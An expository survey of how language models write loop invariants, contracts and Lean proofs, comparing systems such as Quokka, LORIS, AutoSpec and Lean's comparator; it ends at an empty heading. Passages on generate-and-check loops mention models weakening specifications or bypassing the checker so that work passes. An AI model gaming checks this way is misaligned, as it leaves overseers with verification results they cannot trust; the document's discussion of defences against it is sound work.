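# Transformer models in formal verification, specification writing and the formalisation of mathematics

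## Specifications, proofs and the programs that check them

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or other system meets its specification, which is a statement in a formal language of what the system must do. Testing checks a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input that the specification admits. Mathematicians use much the same tools to formalise mathematics. They restate a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks each step of the reasoning.

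Both kinds of work used to take far too much labour for ordinary use. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are changing how much labour is needed. They now write conditions that describe loops, contracts for pieces of code, formulas about how a system behaves over time, theorem statements and whole proofs. A machine can check some of this output before anyone relies on it, but no mechanical check exists for the rest.

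### A program and its contract

Here is a small program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It follows an example in Dafny's getting-started guide, with the names changed.

```
method Spread(a: int, d: int) returns (low: int, high: int)
  requires 0 < d
  ensures low < a < high
{
  low := a - d;
  high := a + d;
}
```

The two lines between the braces do the computation. The line starting with "requires" is a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and the line starting with "ensures" is a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. Without the precondition, Dafny rejects the program because low, a and high are all equal if d is 0, and their order reverses if d is negative. With it, Dafny accepts the program. Callers must then make sure that d is positive, and in return can rely on low < a < high.

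Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation in 1969 that joins the three parts. P {Q} R means that if P holds before program Q starts, R holds when Q finishes. For the program above:

0 < d { low := a − d; high := a + d } low < a < high

Computer scientists call this a Hoare triple, and proving one is largely a matter of calculation. For a condition to hold after v := f, Hoare's assignment axiom requires the same condition, with f in place of v, to hold before. Working backwards from low < a < high, replacing high by a + d and then low by a − d gives a − d < a < a + d. Subtracting a throughout leaves 0 < d, so the precondition is sufficient and no weaker one would be. Loops need a further rule, which relies on a condition that every pass preserves.

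A triple guarantees nothing about a program that never finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with no precondition. Its triple guarantees that, if the program finishes, x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, and the remainder is smaller than y. When y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, and the triple still holds because the program never finishes. Hoare called this kind of guarantee necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Dafny also proves termination, except for loops that the programmer has exempted.

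### Kinds of checker

A checker is any program that accepts or rejects a proof or an annotation. The main kinds differ in their inputs and outputs.

A program verifier such as Dafny takes a program and its annotations, the formal comments that state contracts and intermediate claims. According to Dafny's user guide, the tool translates these into verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, typically Z3. A verification condition is a formula whose truth guarantees that the code meets its contract; for the method above, it amounts to "if 0 < d, then a − d < a < a + d". An SMT solver decides whether any values of the variables make a formula over numbers, arrays and similar data true. The verifier therefore submits the negation of the condition, and if no values satisfy it, the condition always holds. The verifier then either accepts the program or reports an error at a particular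 annotation.

That error may mean that the code violates the annotation or only that the solver failed to find a proof, and according to Dafny's guide, it can be difficult to tell which. Solvers can also run for hours on a formula that looks easy. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes experienced users who develop an intuition for what the solver can handle and design everything around it.

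A model checker takes a model of a system, usually a finite set of states and the permitted moves between them, and a property that every run should satisfy. Engineers often write the property in a temporal logic, a logic for how facts change over time, such as linear temporal logic (LTL). For a road junction, the property might be that two crossing lights are never green together. The model checker explores the states the system can reach and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which here is a run that ends with both lights green. A confirmation applies only to the model, so both lights could still turn green at a real junction whose wiring differs from it.

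A proof assistant takes in definitions, a statement and a proof, all in one formal language, and accepts or rejects the proof. Most of the systems described below use Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes the final decision. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), argues that the kernel should be a few thousand lines long, so that a person can audit all of it, and that users should not have to trust anything else, including any AI. Other people have written their own kernels for Lean, in Rust and in Lean itself. The reason, according to a set of slides (Lean, 2026), is that a disagreement between two independent kernels exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone. De Moura said in an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), that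 two of the kernels now have proofs of their own correctness.

These kinds of tools overlap. Veil, a Lean-based verifier for distributed protocols, produces a failing run when a property is false, as a model checker would, and a full proof when it is true.

### A theorem in Lean

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, begins with the inequality that the geometric mean of two nonnegative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. With the names changed, the Lean version takes three lines.

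```lean
theorem gm_le_am (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol := separates the statement, which comes before it, from the proof. The statement introduces two real numbers x and y, then two hypotheses named hx and hy, and gives the conclusion after the colon. The proof has not been written yet, so "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, takes its place and the file compiles with a warning. A finished proof could show that (x + y)²/4 − xy equals (x − y)²/4, which cannot be negative. The first two lines stay the same however long the proof is, and a reader who wants to know what the theorem claims needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

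Many of those definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-reviewed mathematics, which de Moura put at over 200,000 theorems in February 2026. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, and *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, shows the danger by assuming a falsehood and deriving 2 = 5 from it. "Sorry" uses an axiom that can prove anything, so a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem also reveals any gap that "sorry" has left in the lemmas the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

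### Why fluent formal text can be wrong

A transformer is a neural network architecture that processes sequences of tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of them. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the network's numerical representation of each token with information from other tokens, so the representation of a variable near the end of a file can include information from its declaration near the top. A language model is a transformer trained on large amounts of text and code. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Training lowers the average of −log P(next token | tokens before it), which measures how well the model predicts a text, regardless of what the text means. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, argues that a model fine-tuned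 this way therefore never learns that a theorem in English and its Lean version are the same mathematical object in two notations. A formula with < where ≤ belongs differs from the correct one by a single token and looks just as plausible. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) advocates mechanical checking because the models' mathematical errors are often subtle enough to escape human readers.

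### Proof material

Where a checker stands behind the model, much of this unreliability stops mattering. Soundness is the property of a checker that it never accepts a proof of something false. Given a sound checker, a proof may come from an expert, a student, a random search or a language model that invents half its lemmas, and acceptance means the same in each case. The same goes for everything else that exists only to get a proof through: invariants, intermediate assertions, lemmas. All of it is proof material, and it counts for nothing until a checker has tested it. (Soundness is still an assumption about software. Lean has had a bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked, as described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).)

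In an example from the ImperialViolet post, the author had written a decompressor in Lean for the Zstandard file format, which uses a table of states to decode data, and wanted a theorem about the function that builds the table. The theorem states that the table has the right size, that each symbol gets the number of states its probability calls for, that no state leads outside the table, and that for every symbol that can occur and every target state, exactly one state of that symbol leads to the target. Several language models could each prove all this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. The author checked only that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no "sorry". The models had to rewrite some of the table-building code because its style made proof awkward, but this does not weaken the result, because the theorem applies to the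 rewritten code.

A proof checker also provides useful information when it rejects a proof. The usual arrangement is a generate-and-check loop, in which a language model proposes a proof and the checker tests it. If the checker rejects the proof, a surrounding program returns the error to the model, which tries again until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out. AIProver returns Lean's diagnostics word for word. These give the position of each error, the proof step that failed with the goals still open, or the type that Lean expected and the type it found. Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models because, if the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again.

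De Moura argues that proof assistants suit the loop better than push-button solvers do, because a model can see the current goal and the available hypotheses after every step, whereas a bare pass or fail gives it no guidance. De Moura has a stake in the question and somewhat overstates the contrast, since Dafny's errors at least identify the annotation that failed. But an open goal is certainly more useful than an error that may only mean the solver stopped without an answer.

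### Statements

A program can check a proof, but there is no comparable test of whether a specification states what was intended. Dafny's guide gives the example of a method meant to return the absolute value of an integer, whose only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. A body that returns 0 for every input satisfies this postcondition, so Dafny accepts it. Adding the postcondition that the result equals either the input or its negative rules out every result except the absolute value.

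A tool that flagged every postcondition admitting more than one answer would also flag those that are loose on purpose. For example, the University of Maryland's *Getting Started with Dafny* specifies a method that returns some whole number from 0 up to but not including n, and leaves the choice to the implementation, so always returning 0 is correct. Formally, this contract is like one left loose by oversight. The difference lies in what the author wanted, which appears nowhere in the file.

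Checkers do catch some bad statements. A false statement has no proof, so a model that repeatedly fails to find one may be working on a false statement. De Moura counts it as a benefit of proving that wrong assumptions lead to obligations nobody can discharge. Using a weak statement can also reveal its weakness. When Dafny's guide calls the absolute-value method on 3 and asserts that the result is 3, Dafny cannot prove the assertion, because outside the method it relies only on the contract. Checkers still accept a statement that is true and provable but differs from the one its author had in mind.

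De Moura reports an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. This is a strong guarantee, but a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which rules out that possibility. The theorem covers only inputs under one gigabyte, a limit that Claude chose without being asked and that was sufficient to complete the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, later reported more than 105 million automated trial runs of the library. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, for which no theorem existed. The post describes this as a missing specification.

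The size limit in the zlib theorem is harmless, but it shows how a generate-and-check loop can go wrong when the model may edit the statement as well as the proof. The model can then remove an error by weakening the statement instead of improving the proof. In the small Dafny program, the right repair was to require 0 < d. Requiring d < d would also have satisfied the verifier, but only because no call could ever meet that precondition, so the program's guarantee would never apply. Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator that prevents this for theorems. A trusted person writes the statement in one file, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the tool checks whether a proof from elsewhere proves exactly that statement. The trusted file may still contain a human error, according to Lean's reference manual.

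Kleppmann expects the difficulty of verification to move from proofs to specifications, and regards this as progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. That is plausible when a person writes the specification. De Moura adds a useful shortcut, using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. It is harder to be optimistic about autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical or technical language into a formal language, because there the model writes the statement too. Jana and colleagues list four requirements for a translated theorem and proof: Lean must accept the text, the proof must have no gaps, the formal theorem must be the same as the informal one, and the formal proof must follow the informal argument. Lean checks the first two. Jana and colleagues say the last two need a judge because the question is undecidable,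 though a more basic obstacle is that the informal source is not in a formal language. In practice the judge is another language model, a person or both. In *MathAdv* (2026), a study of theorem-proving models, Lean's compiler exposes syntax errors in the translated problems, and a second model and a human expert then check the meaning.

A Lean version of a mathematical statement can compile without matching the original's meaning. Jana and colleagues report that on ShadowBench, a set of 178 statements from research mathematics, the best system produced Lean text that compiled for 61.8% of the statements and matched the original meaning for 11.2%.

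## Loop invariants proposed by language models

Hoare's assignment axiom reduced the two assignments in Spread to a short calculation. A loop is harder because nobody knows in advance how many times its body will run, so one cannot substitute backwards through every assignment. Verifiers instead use a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. Someone has to find that invariant, and researchers have spent more than forty years trying to automate the search.

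Language models are worth trying as a source of loop invariants because the verifier checks each proposed invariant, so a bad one can only waste time. The main questions are how often models find good invariants and whether these allow any proofs that older tools could not produce.

### The loop rule

Take a loop that repeats its body S for as long as B is true. Let P be what holds just before the loop and Q the goal, which should hold just after it. Hoare's rule asks for a condition I that meets three conditions:

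- Entry: P implies I.
- Preservation: if I and B hold, I holds again after one run of S. In Hoare's notation, I ∧ B {S} I.
- Exit: if I holds and B is false, Q holds.

This is mathematical induction, with entry as the base case and preservation as the inductive step. Together they show that I is true after any number of passes, and the goal then follows from exit.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a counter x that starts at 3 and grows by 7 on each pass of a loop. The loop may stop at any point, and the goal is to prove that x is not 700 when it stops. Only the last of the four candidate invariants below works.

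| Candidate | Entry | Preservation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 | fails: x starts at 3 | holds | holds |
| x ≠ 700 | holds | fails: 693 becomes 700 | holds |
| x is positive | holds | holds | fails: 700 is positive |
| x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 | holds | holds | holds |

The goal, x ≠ 700, is correct, meaning that it is true throughout every run, because the counter never reaches 693. But it is not inductive, meaning that it does not pass both entry and preservation. Preservation covers every state that satisfies the candidate, including states the program cannot reach, and one pass takes 693 to 700. The condition "x is positive" is inductive but too weak to prove the goal. The remainder condition is correct, inductive and strong enough to prove it.

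When a candidate fails, an SMT solver can usually find where. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains what each kind of failure implies for the next candidate. A failure at entry gives a state that the next candidate must admit, here x = 3. A failure at exit gives a state it must exclude, here x = 700. A failure of preservation gives the states before and after a pass through the loop, such as 693 and 700, and the next candidate must either exclude the first or admit both.

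No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop that has one and report when none exists. To see why, take any program and write a loop that runs it one step at a time and stops if the program halts. Let the goal after the loop be a false statement, such as 0 = 1. A Hoare triple holds automatically if the loop never finishes, so a suitable invariant exists exactly when the program runs forever (given a language rich enough to describe the program's states). The algorithm would therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Invariants can also be hard to find for less contrived programs. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026), even a simple loop over integers may need an invariant with non-linear arithmetic, a long list of linear constraints, or an extra variable that the source code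 lacks.

Every practical tool works by generating candidate loop invariants, which may be wrong. Classical tools try conditions of a fixed form or derive candidates from proofs about short runs of the loop. A language model generates candidates from the code.

### From Daikon to repair systems

Researchers trained neural networks to propose loop invariants before they used transformers for the task. Code2Inv, from 2018, trained a network by reinforcement learning, with feedback from an SMT solver. It solved 92 of 133 small C programs, according to *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). LEMUR, a system built around GPT-4, solved 107. Bharti and colleagues then solved all 133 with each of three OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and o3-mini), using Z3 as the checker, so no later system can score higher on this test set. With o1, the first proposal was sufficient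 for every program.

Pei and colleagues ran the first systematic test of language models on this task in 2023. They graded the models against Daikon, a tool that runs a program on test inputs and reports the properties that held in every run. If Daikon had watched the counter above for ten passes, it could have reported that x never exceeds 73, which the eleventh pass would have refuted. Wei and colleagues call the grading unsound because a model could earn credit for matching a false guess like this. A model could also lose credit for writing a true invariant differently from Daikon, such as a ≥ 1 instead of a > 0 for a whole number a. Nobody checked whether the invariants were strong enough to prove anything.

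Later systems added a checker to test the language model's output and methods to repair it. LEMUR makes each unproved candidate a new goal, prompts the model for further invariants to prove it, and backtracks if that fails. Loopy pools the candidates and applies a classic procedure called Houdini, which repeatedly discards those the verifier cannot establish until the rest can be proved together. It also prompts the model to repair failures. LaM4Inv filters the pieces of the language model's answers with a bounded model checker, which explores runs up to a fixed length, and then assembles a new invariant from the pieces that remain.

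### Quokka and its two queries

Wei and colleagues suspected that better models no longer needed so much rescuing. Their system, Quokka, takes a single invariant from the model, for the head of a single loop, and uses it as it stands. The checker is UAutomizer, a leading classical verifier for C, which also searches for invariants on its own. Quokka sends it two queries at the same time:

- Does the candidate hold whenever execution reaches the head of the loop?
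- Does the goal hold, assuming the candidate?

To assume the candidate invariant, Quokka inserts an "assume" statement, which cuts off any run on which the candidate is false. If UAutomizer refutes the goal even under this assumption, Quokka reports that the goal is false. If UAutomizer proves both the candidate and, under the assumption, the goal, Quokka reports that the goal is true. Any other result is inconclusive.

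These verdicts are sound if UAutomizer is, because an assumption can remove runs of a program but never add any. A run that breaks the goal under the assumption is also a run of the original program, so the refutation is valid even if the candidate is false. Once UAutomizer has proved the candidate true on every run, the assumption removes nothing, so a proof that relies on it also applies to the original program. Evaluating a C expression can change a variable, which would invalidate this reasoning, so Quokka rejects any candidate that contains an operator such as ++ or a plain assignment.

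Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 C programs with loops from SV-COMP, a competition for software verifiers. The programs average 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in earlier test sets, and many have several loops, several functions, arrays or pointers. The last two columns of the table give the number of programs that Quokka solved within the time limit but UAutomizer alone did not.

| Model | Invariants verified | Extra solved at 60 s | Extra solved at 500 s |
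|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |

Stronger models write more correct invariants, and GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, so newer models probably do better still. GPT-5.2's gain over UAutomizer is 21 programs out of 866 when both have a minute, and one program when both have 500 seconds. Wei and colleagues conclude that models struggle with the hardest problems. That is difficult to conclude from these figures alone, because they say they concentrated on problems UAutomizer can solve within the time budget, in order to measure speed. On such problems, a model can add almost nothing at 500 seconds, however good its invariants are.

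Most of the failures were timeouts. Wei and colleagues picked 50 of these at random and read the invariants by hand. In 19 of them the model had repeated the goal word for word, and in 4 more it had nearly done so. Nine invariants were trivial bounds that missed what the loop does, 7 were false, and 5 were strong but still timed out. In the remaining 6, the invariant was correct and the program's assertion was false.

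A candidate that repeats the goal doesn't help, because proving it is the same as solving the original problem. The repetition can be hard to spot, as in one program where the goal was y² − 2x + y = 0 and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. Other timeouts are due to the verifier rather than the model's proposal. In one case, two counters both started at 0 and grew by 1 on each pass, and the model proposed that they were equal. This is true and takes one line to prove by hand, but UAutomizer timed out on it.

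### LORIS and the missing upper bound

Quokka gives the model one attempt, but most other systems let it try again with feedback on the failure. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Mistral-large produced a valid invariant for up to 78% of 210 problems but repaired at most 16% of the wrong ones, even with Z3's report of what had failed. Preservation was the hardest condition to satisfy. When asked to satisfy one condition at a time, GPT-4o succeeded on 45% of problems for entry, 40% for exit and 15% for preservation.

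Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, propose looking for the mistake in the model's own reasoning. They explain their system, LORIS, with the following program (names changed). A variable s starts at 0. For each k from 1 to n, the loop unpredictably either adds 1 to s or subtracts 1. The goal is to prove that s ends up between −n and n.

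GPT-4o proposed that s always lies between −(k − 1) and k − 1, that k is at least 1, and that n is positive. These invariants are true and inductive, but they do not prove the goal. The loop stops when k exceeds n, and the invariants do not limit how far k can exceed it, so they allow k = n + 5 and s = n + 4 at the exit. Adding the upper bound k ≤ n + 1 forces k to equal n + 1 at the exit, which keeps s between −n and n.

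Li and colleagues first tried telling the model that its invariants were correct but insufficient. The model replaced the bound on s with the goal, which is not inductive because a pass through the loop can increase s from n to n + 1. LORIS instead asks the model to prove the failed condition step by step in ordinary language. A separate model session translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver tests each implication. In this example, the solver rejected "if k > n, then k = n + 1". LORIS reported that step to the model, which then added the upper bound, and verification succeeded.

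The translation into logic is a small piece of autoformalisation, and it goes wrong fairly often. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 of them right. In some of the others, the model had turned the program's instruction x = x + 1 into an equation, which no number satisfies. A bad translation gives the model a misleading hint and wastes time, but the verifier Frama-C still determines whether the invariants are accepted.

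Li and colleagues ran LORIS with GPT-4.1 five times on each of the 460 C programs in the main test set, all of which have a single loop and numerical variables. It solved 445 programs (96.7%) at least once. It succeeded in 93.1% of all 2,300 runs, and this figure is the better guide to what a user can expect from one run. Of the 2,141 successful runs, 882 needed at least one round of feedback. LaM4Inv, with the same model, solved 414 programs at least once and succeeded in 84.6% of runs. On a further 50 programs with non-linear properties, GPT-4.1 solved 45, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini each solved 47.

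Feedback on single steps does not help when the model is wrong about how the whole program behaves. In one program that LORIS failed to solve, a branch inside the loop flips the sign of y, but the other variables never take the values needed to run that branch, so y never becomes negative. GPT-4.1 treated y as possibly negative, and after feedback it tried to fix its handling of the negative case instead of ruling that case out.

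### Why "nearly all solved" and "little gain" are both true

LORIS solves nearly all of its test set, while Quokka adds almost nothing to UAutomizer at 500 seconds. These results come from different programs and comparisons, so they do not conflict.

Of the 460 LORIS programs, 313 are short, single-loop programs from the set behind LaM4Inv. Wei and colleagues ran UAutomizer without a language model on all 316 programs in that set. It solved 299 within ten seconds, while LaM4Inv had solved 144 by then and needed ten minutes to reach 299. The result was similar on Loopy's set, where UAutomizer solved 413 of 469 programs in ten minutes and Loopy solved 403. A high score on such programs mostly shows that they are easy for several kinds of tool. The same caution applies to Fan and colleagues, whose tool LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems, 313 of them from the LaM4Inv set. Neither Fan and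 colleagues nor Li and colleagues included UAutomizer in their comparisons. Pirzada and colleagues solved 431 of 499 problems with an open model on one local machine, which is useful to companies that cannot send their code elsewhere. But a simple symbolic search solved 75 problems in their tests before any model was used.

Selection can also favour the language models. The 47 programs assembled for LEMUR are ones that UAutomizer could not solve within ten minutes, so UAutomizer scores 0 by construction, while LEMUR with GPT-5.2 solved 20 and Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24. Models therefore do find invariants that a leading classical tool misses, but it is less clear how often they do so on programs that were not chosen for the purpose. Wei and colleagues took a random sample of 50 programs that UAutomizer had failed to solve, and LEMUR solved 12. The test set in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*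 (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) included 20 cases on which UAutomizer timed out, and GPT-5.2 resolved two or three of them per run. These samples are small, but they suggest that models solve between about a tenth and a quarter of the problems that UAutomizer cannot.

The tools also differ in whether they search for invariants themselves, which probably matters most to someone choosing between them. UAutomizer does, so a model's suggestions compete with its own search. Frama-C, which LORIS uses, has no such search built in, and Dafny expects the programmer to write the invariants. Users of those two tools usually have to write any invariants a model doesn't supply, so a model that supplies most of them is very useful, regardless of how UAutomizer would have done on the same loop.

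### Fine-tuning and repeated sampling

A small model that runs on an ordinary computer would be the most convenient source of invariants, but small models are poor at proposing them without further training. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write new C programs, ran UAutomizer on them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the invariants in the resulting proofs. This helped only slightly, raising the number of verified invariants from 419 to 431 and the number of extra programs solved within a minute from 5 to 7.

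Pinto and colleagues blame the training data. In their example, a loop starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y on each pass until y is no longer positive. The goal is to prove that x > y when the loop ends. UAutomizer's invariant for this loop had 603 characters and 21 cases. A person would write 5x + 3y = 300. This holds at the start, and each pass preserves it by adding 15 to the left side and subtracting 15. At the exit y is at most 0, so x is at least 60. A model trained on the long version learns how UAutomizer writes invariants but little about loops.

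One remedy for long invariants is to have a language model shorten them, keeping a rewrite only if the verifier proves that it holds and suffices for the goal. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B produced an invariant that UAutomizer could prove 22.8% of the time on 123 harder test cases. Fine-tuning on the original long invariants raised this to 29.3%, and fine-tuning on the shortened ones raised it to 44.4%. On the easier cases, fine-tuning on the original ones lowered the rate from 42.3% to 26.9%.

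An invariant can be provable without making verification faster. On the harder cases, UAutomizer could prove 72.4% of GPT-5.2's invariants, but only 37.1% sped up verification. Those that did gave an average speed-up of more than tenfold. UAutomizer proved only 43.4% of the invariants from a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, yet that model matched GPT-5.2 on overall time, at about 163 seconds per case compared with 193 for UAutomizer alone. These times assume that UAutomizer also runs without the invariant and that whichever run finishes first counts, so a useless invariant adds no time.

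King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, create more training data from a fixed set of verified programs by deliberately breaking their invariants. One edit changes a bound on a list index from "at most the length of the list" to "less than the length". The changed invariant fails at entry if the list is empty, and fails preservation on the last pass. They pair each broken invariant with Dafny's error message and the correct version to train the model to repair invariants. On 472 Dafny programs that need their invariants to verify, Gemma-4-E4B rose from 8.1% solved in one attempt to 50.8%, and Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3% to 53.6%. The system lets the models insert only invariants, so they could not weaken the contracts.

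Breaking the invariants accounts for only part of the improvement. Gemma reached 44.3% when King and Koutavas only deleted invariants and trained it to fill them in, using far fewer examples. Adding examples with broken invariants raised this to 48.1% under the same settings, and some of that difference may come from longer training.

Best-of-N sampling requires no training. The system draws N candidate invariants from the same model and, because a verifier can check each one, keeps whichever leads to the fastest proof. With GPT-5.2 and eight candidates, Quokka solved 25 programs within a minute that UAutomizer did not, compared with 21 with one candidate. Each candidate needs two verifier queries, so eight candidates need sixteen queries at once. With more than eight, the queries began to compete for memory and the gains stopped.

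### Several loops, arrays and the heap

Programs with several loops are harder because each loop's invariants have to supply the facts that the other loops need. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a short sorting program. The outer loop keeps the first part of an array in order and adds one element to it on each pass. The inner loop moves the new element down to its place by successive swaps. The outer loop has a simple invariant, that the elements processed so far are in order. To preserve it, the inner loop needs three invariants of its own: the elements below the moving one are in order, the moving one and those above it are in order, and nothing below it exceeds anything above it.

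LEMUR, LaM4Inv and AutoSpec found the inner-loop invariant about the elements below but missed the other two. Those two seem unnecessary when the inner loop is considered alone, because they serve only to re-establish the outer invariant when the inner loop ends. InvWeaver works backwards from the outer invariant to find what is missing, much as one does with Hoare's assignment axiom for straight-line code, and gives the model the result as a target for the inner loop.

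It solved 72 of 82 problems with several loops, at least 32 more than any of the seven tools Wu and colleagues compared it with, including UAutomizer. This is a much larger lead over a classical tool than Quokka's, and the programs often need invariants about every element of an array. However, Wu and colleagues assembled many of the problems from a standard algorithms textbook, and those algorithms surely appear many times in a language model's training data. It might do less well on unfamiliar code with a similar structure.

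Linked lists, trees and other structures that a program builds in memory as it runs raise a different problem. Two pointers may lead to the same location, so a change made through one can make a fact about the other false without warning. Verifiers for such programs use separation logic, in which a statement about a memory location also asserts sole ownership of it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) gives the example of two list nodes that each own their "next" field, which means the two fields must be distinct locations. An invariant for a loop over a list must therefore account for the ownership of every node at every pass. Li and colleagues note that language models do poorly when asked for such invariants directly. They expect LORIS could be extended to separation logic, but so far they have tested it only on numbers.

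## Annotations and proofs for whole programs

Loop invariants are a small part of verifying a large program. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) examined expert-written proofs for 849 functions in eight verified systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Loop invariants made up less than 2% of the lines. The experts relied much more on lemmas, averaging 2.6 per function.

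Most work on whole programs takes the specification as given. The language model writes whatever the verifier needs to prove that the program meets it, which may include loop invariants, assertions, lemmas, contracts for inner functions and sometimes the code itself. Nearly all of this is proof material, so a mistake in it should only waste time, provided the model cannot alter the specification or bypass the checker, but models have done both.

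### From annotations to proof obligations

Frama-C is a verifier for C programs. Its annotations are written in a language called ACSL and placed inside comments, so a C compiler ignores them. The function below swaps two numbers in memory. It follows an example in *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), with the names changed.

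```c
/*@ requires \valid(p) && \valid(q);
    assigns *p, *q;
    ensures *p == \old(*q);
    ensures *q == \old(*p);
*/
void swap(int *p, int *q) {
  int t = *p;
  *p = *q;
  *q = t;
}
```

Here p and q are addresses, and *p is the number stored at p. The precondition requires that the program can safely read and write at both addresses. The expression \old(*q) means the number at q before the call, so the postconditions together require that the two numbers are swapped. The "assigns" line allows no other change to memory.

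Frama-C turns the contract and the body into proof obligations, another name for verification conditions:

- Every read or write through p or q uses a valid address.
- The body changes nothing in memory except *p and *q.
- Both postconditions hold at the end.

The precondition guarantees that the addresses are valid, and the only writes to memory outside the function are to *p and *q. If p and q are different addresses, the postconditions can be proved by working backwards, as with Hoare's assignment axiom. Before the last line runs, t must equal the old *p, and *p must equal the old *q. Before the middle line, t must equal the old *p, and *q must still have its old value. Before the first line, *p and *q must both have their old values, which they do.

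This simple substitution fails if p and q hold the same address. Frama-C's formulas therefore have to describe memory itself so that the solver can cover both cases, and the contract for swap holds in both.

Dafny and Verus generate obligations in much the same way, but differ in what the programmer has to prove. Verus checks programs written in Rust, whose rules prevent two writable references from pointing to the same location, so the programmer does not have to prove this. However, Rust's ordinary integers have a fixed size. The Dafny method Spread, which computes a − d and a + d, uses unbounded integers, so 0 < d is a sufficient precondition. A Verus version with 32-bit integers would also need a precondition that both results fit into 32 bits.

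### Contracts for inner functions

At a call, all three verifiers rely only on the called function's contract, so it has to suit both the caller and the body.

A bubble sort moves along the array and calls swap wherever an element exceeds its right-hand neighbour, which carries the largest element so far to the right. The loop invariant is that the element at position j is at least as large as every element before it. If the contract omitted the postcondition about *q, swap would still verify, but the sort would not. After a swap, the verifier would have no information about the number now at position j + 1, so it couldn't prove that the invariant still held. Without the "assigns" line, it would have to allow for a change to any element of the array.

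A contract can also be too strong for the body. If the contract required *p to be at most *q afterwards, the body would fail to verify, because swapping 1 and 2 leaves the larger number first. A precondition that *p exceeds *q would fix this. Bubble sort could meet it, since it swaps only elements that are out of order, but other callers might not.

AutoSpec, the system that Wen and colleagues built, writes such contracts from the bottom up. It first works out which functions call which, treating each loop as a separate unit. For bubble sort, the order is swap, the inner loop, the outer loop, the sorting function and the main program. For each unit, the model receives the code and the contracts already written for anything it calls, and proposes a set of annotations. Frama-C tests them, and AutoSpec discards those that fail. (With nested loops, it waits until it has invariants for all of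 them.)

This filter removes annotations that are too strong for the code, but weak ones remain. This becomes apparent only at the end, when the verifier can't prove the property the user asked for. AutoSpec then returns to the bottom and asks the model for more annotations, for up to five rounds. Once the proof succeeds, it deletes any annotation the proof doesn't need.

AutoSpec verified 199 of 251 C programs, compared with 125 for earlier tools, but 200 of the 251 needed only loop invariants, so the total is limited evidence of how well it writes contracts. Wen and colleagues also applied AutoSpec successfully to six functions from a real parser for security certificates. *AutoACSL* (2026), a later system for the same task, gives the model more information from an analysis of the code, such as where it contains recursion or arithmetic, and uses Frama-C's errors to prompt it for a better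 attempt.

### DafnyBench, AutoVerus and the vericoding benchmark

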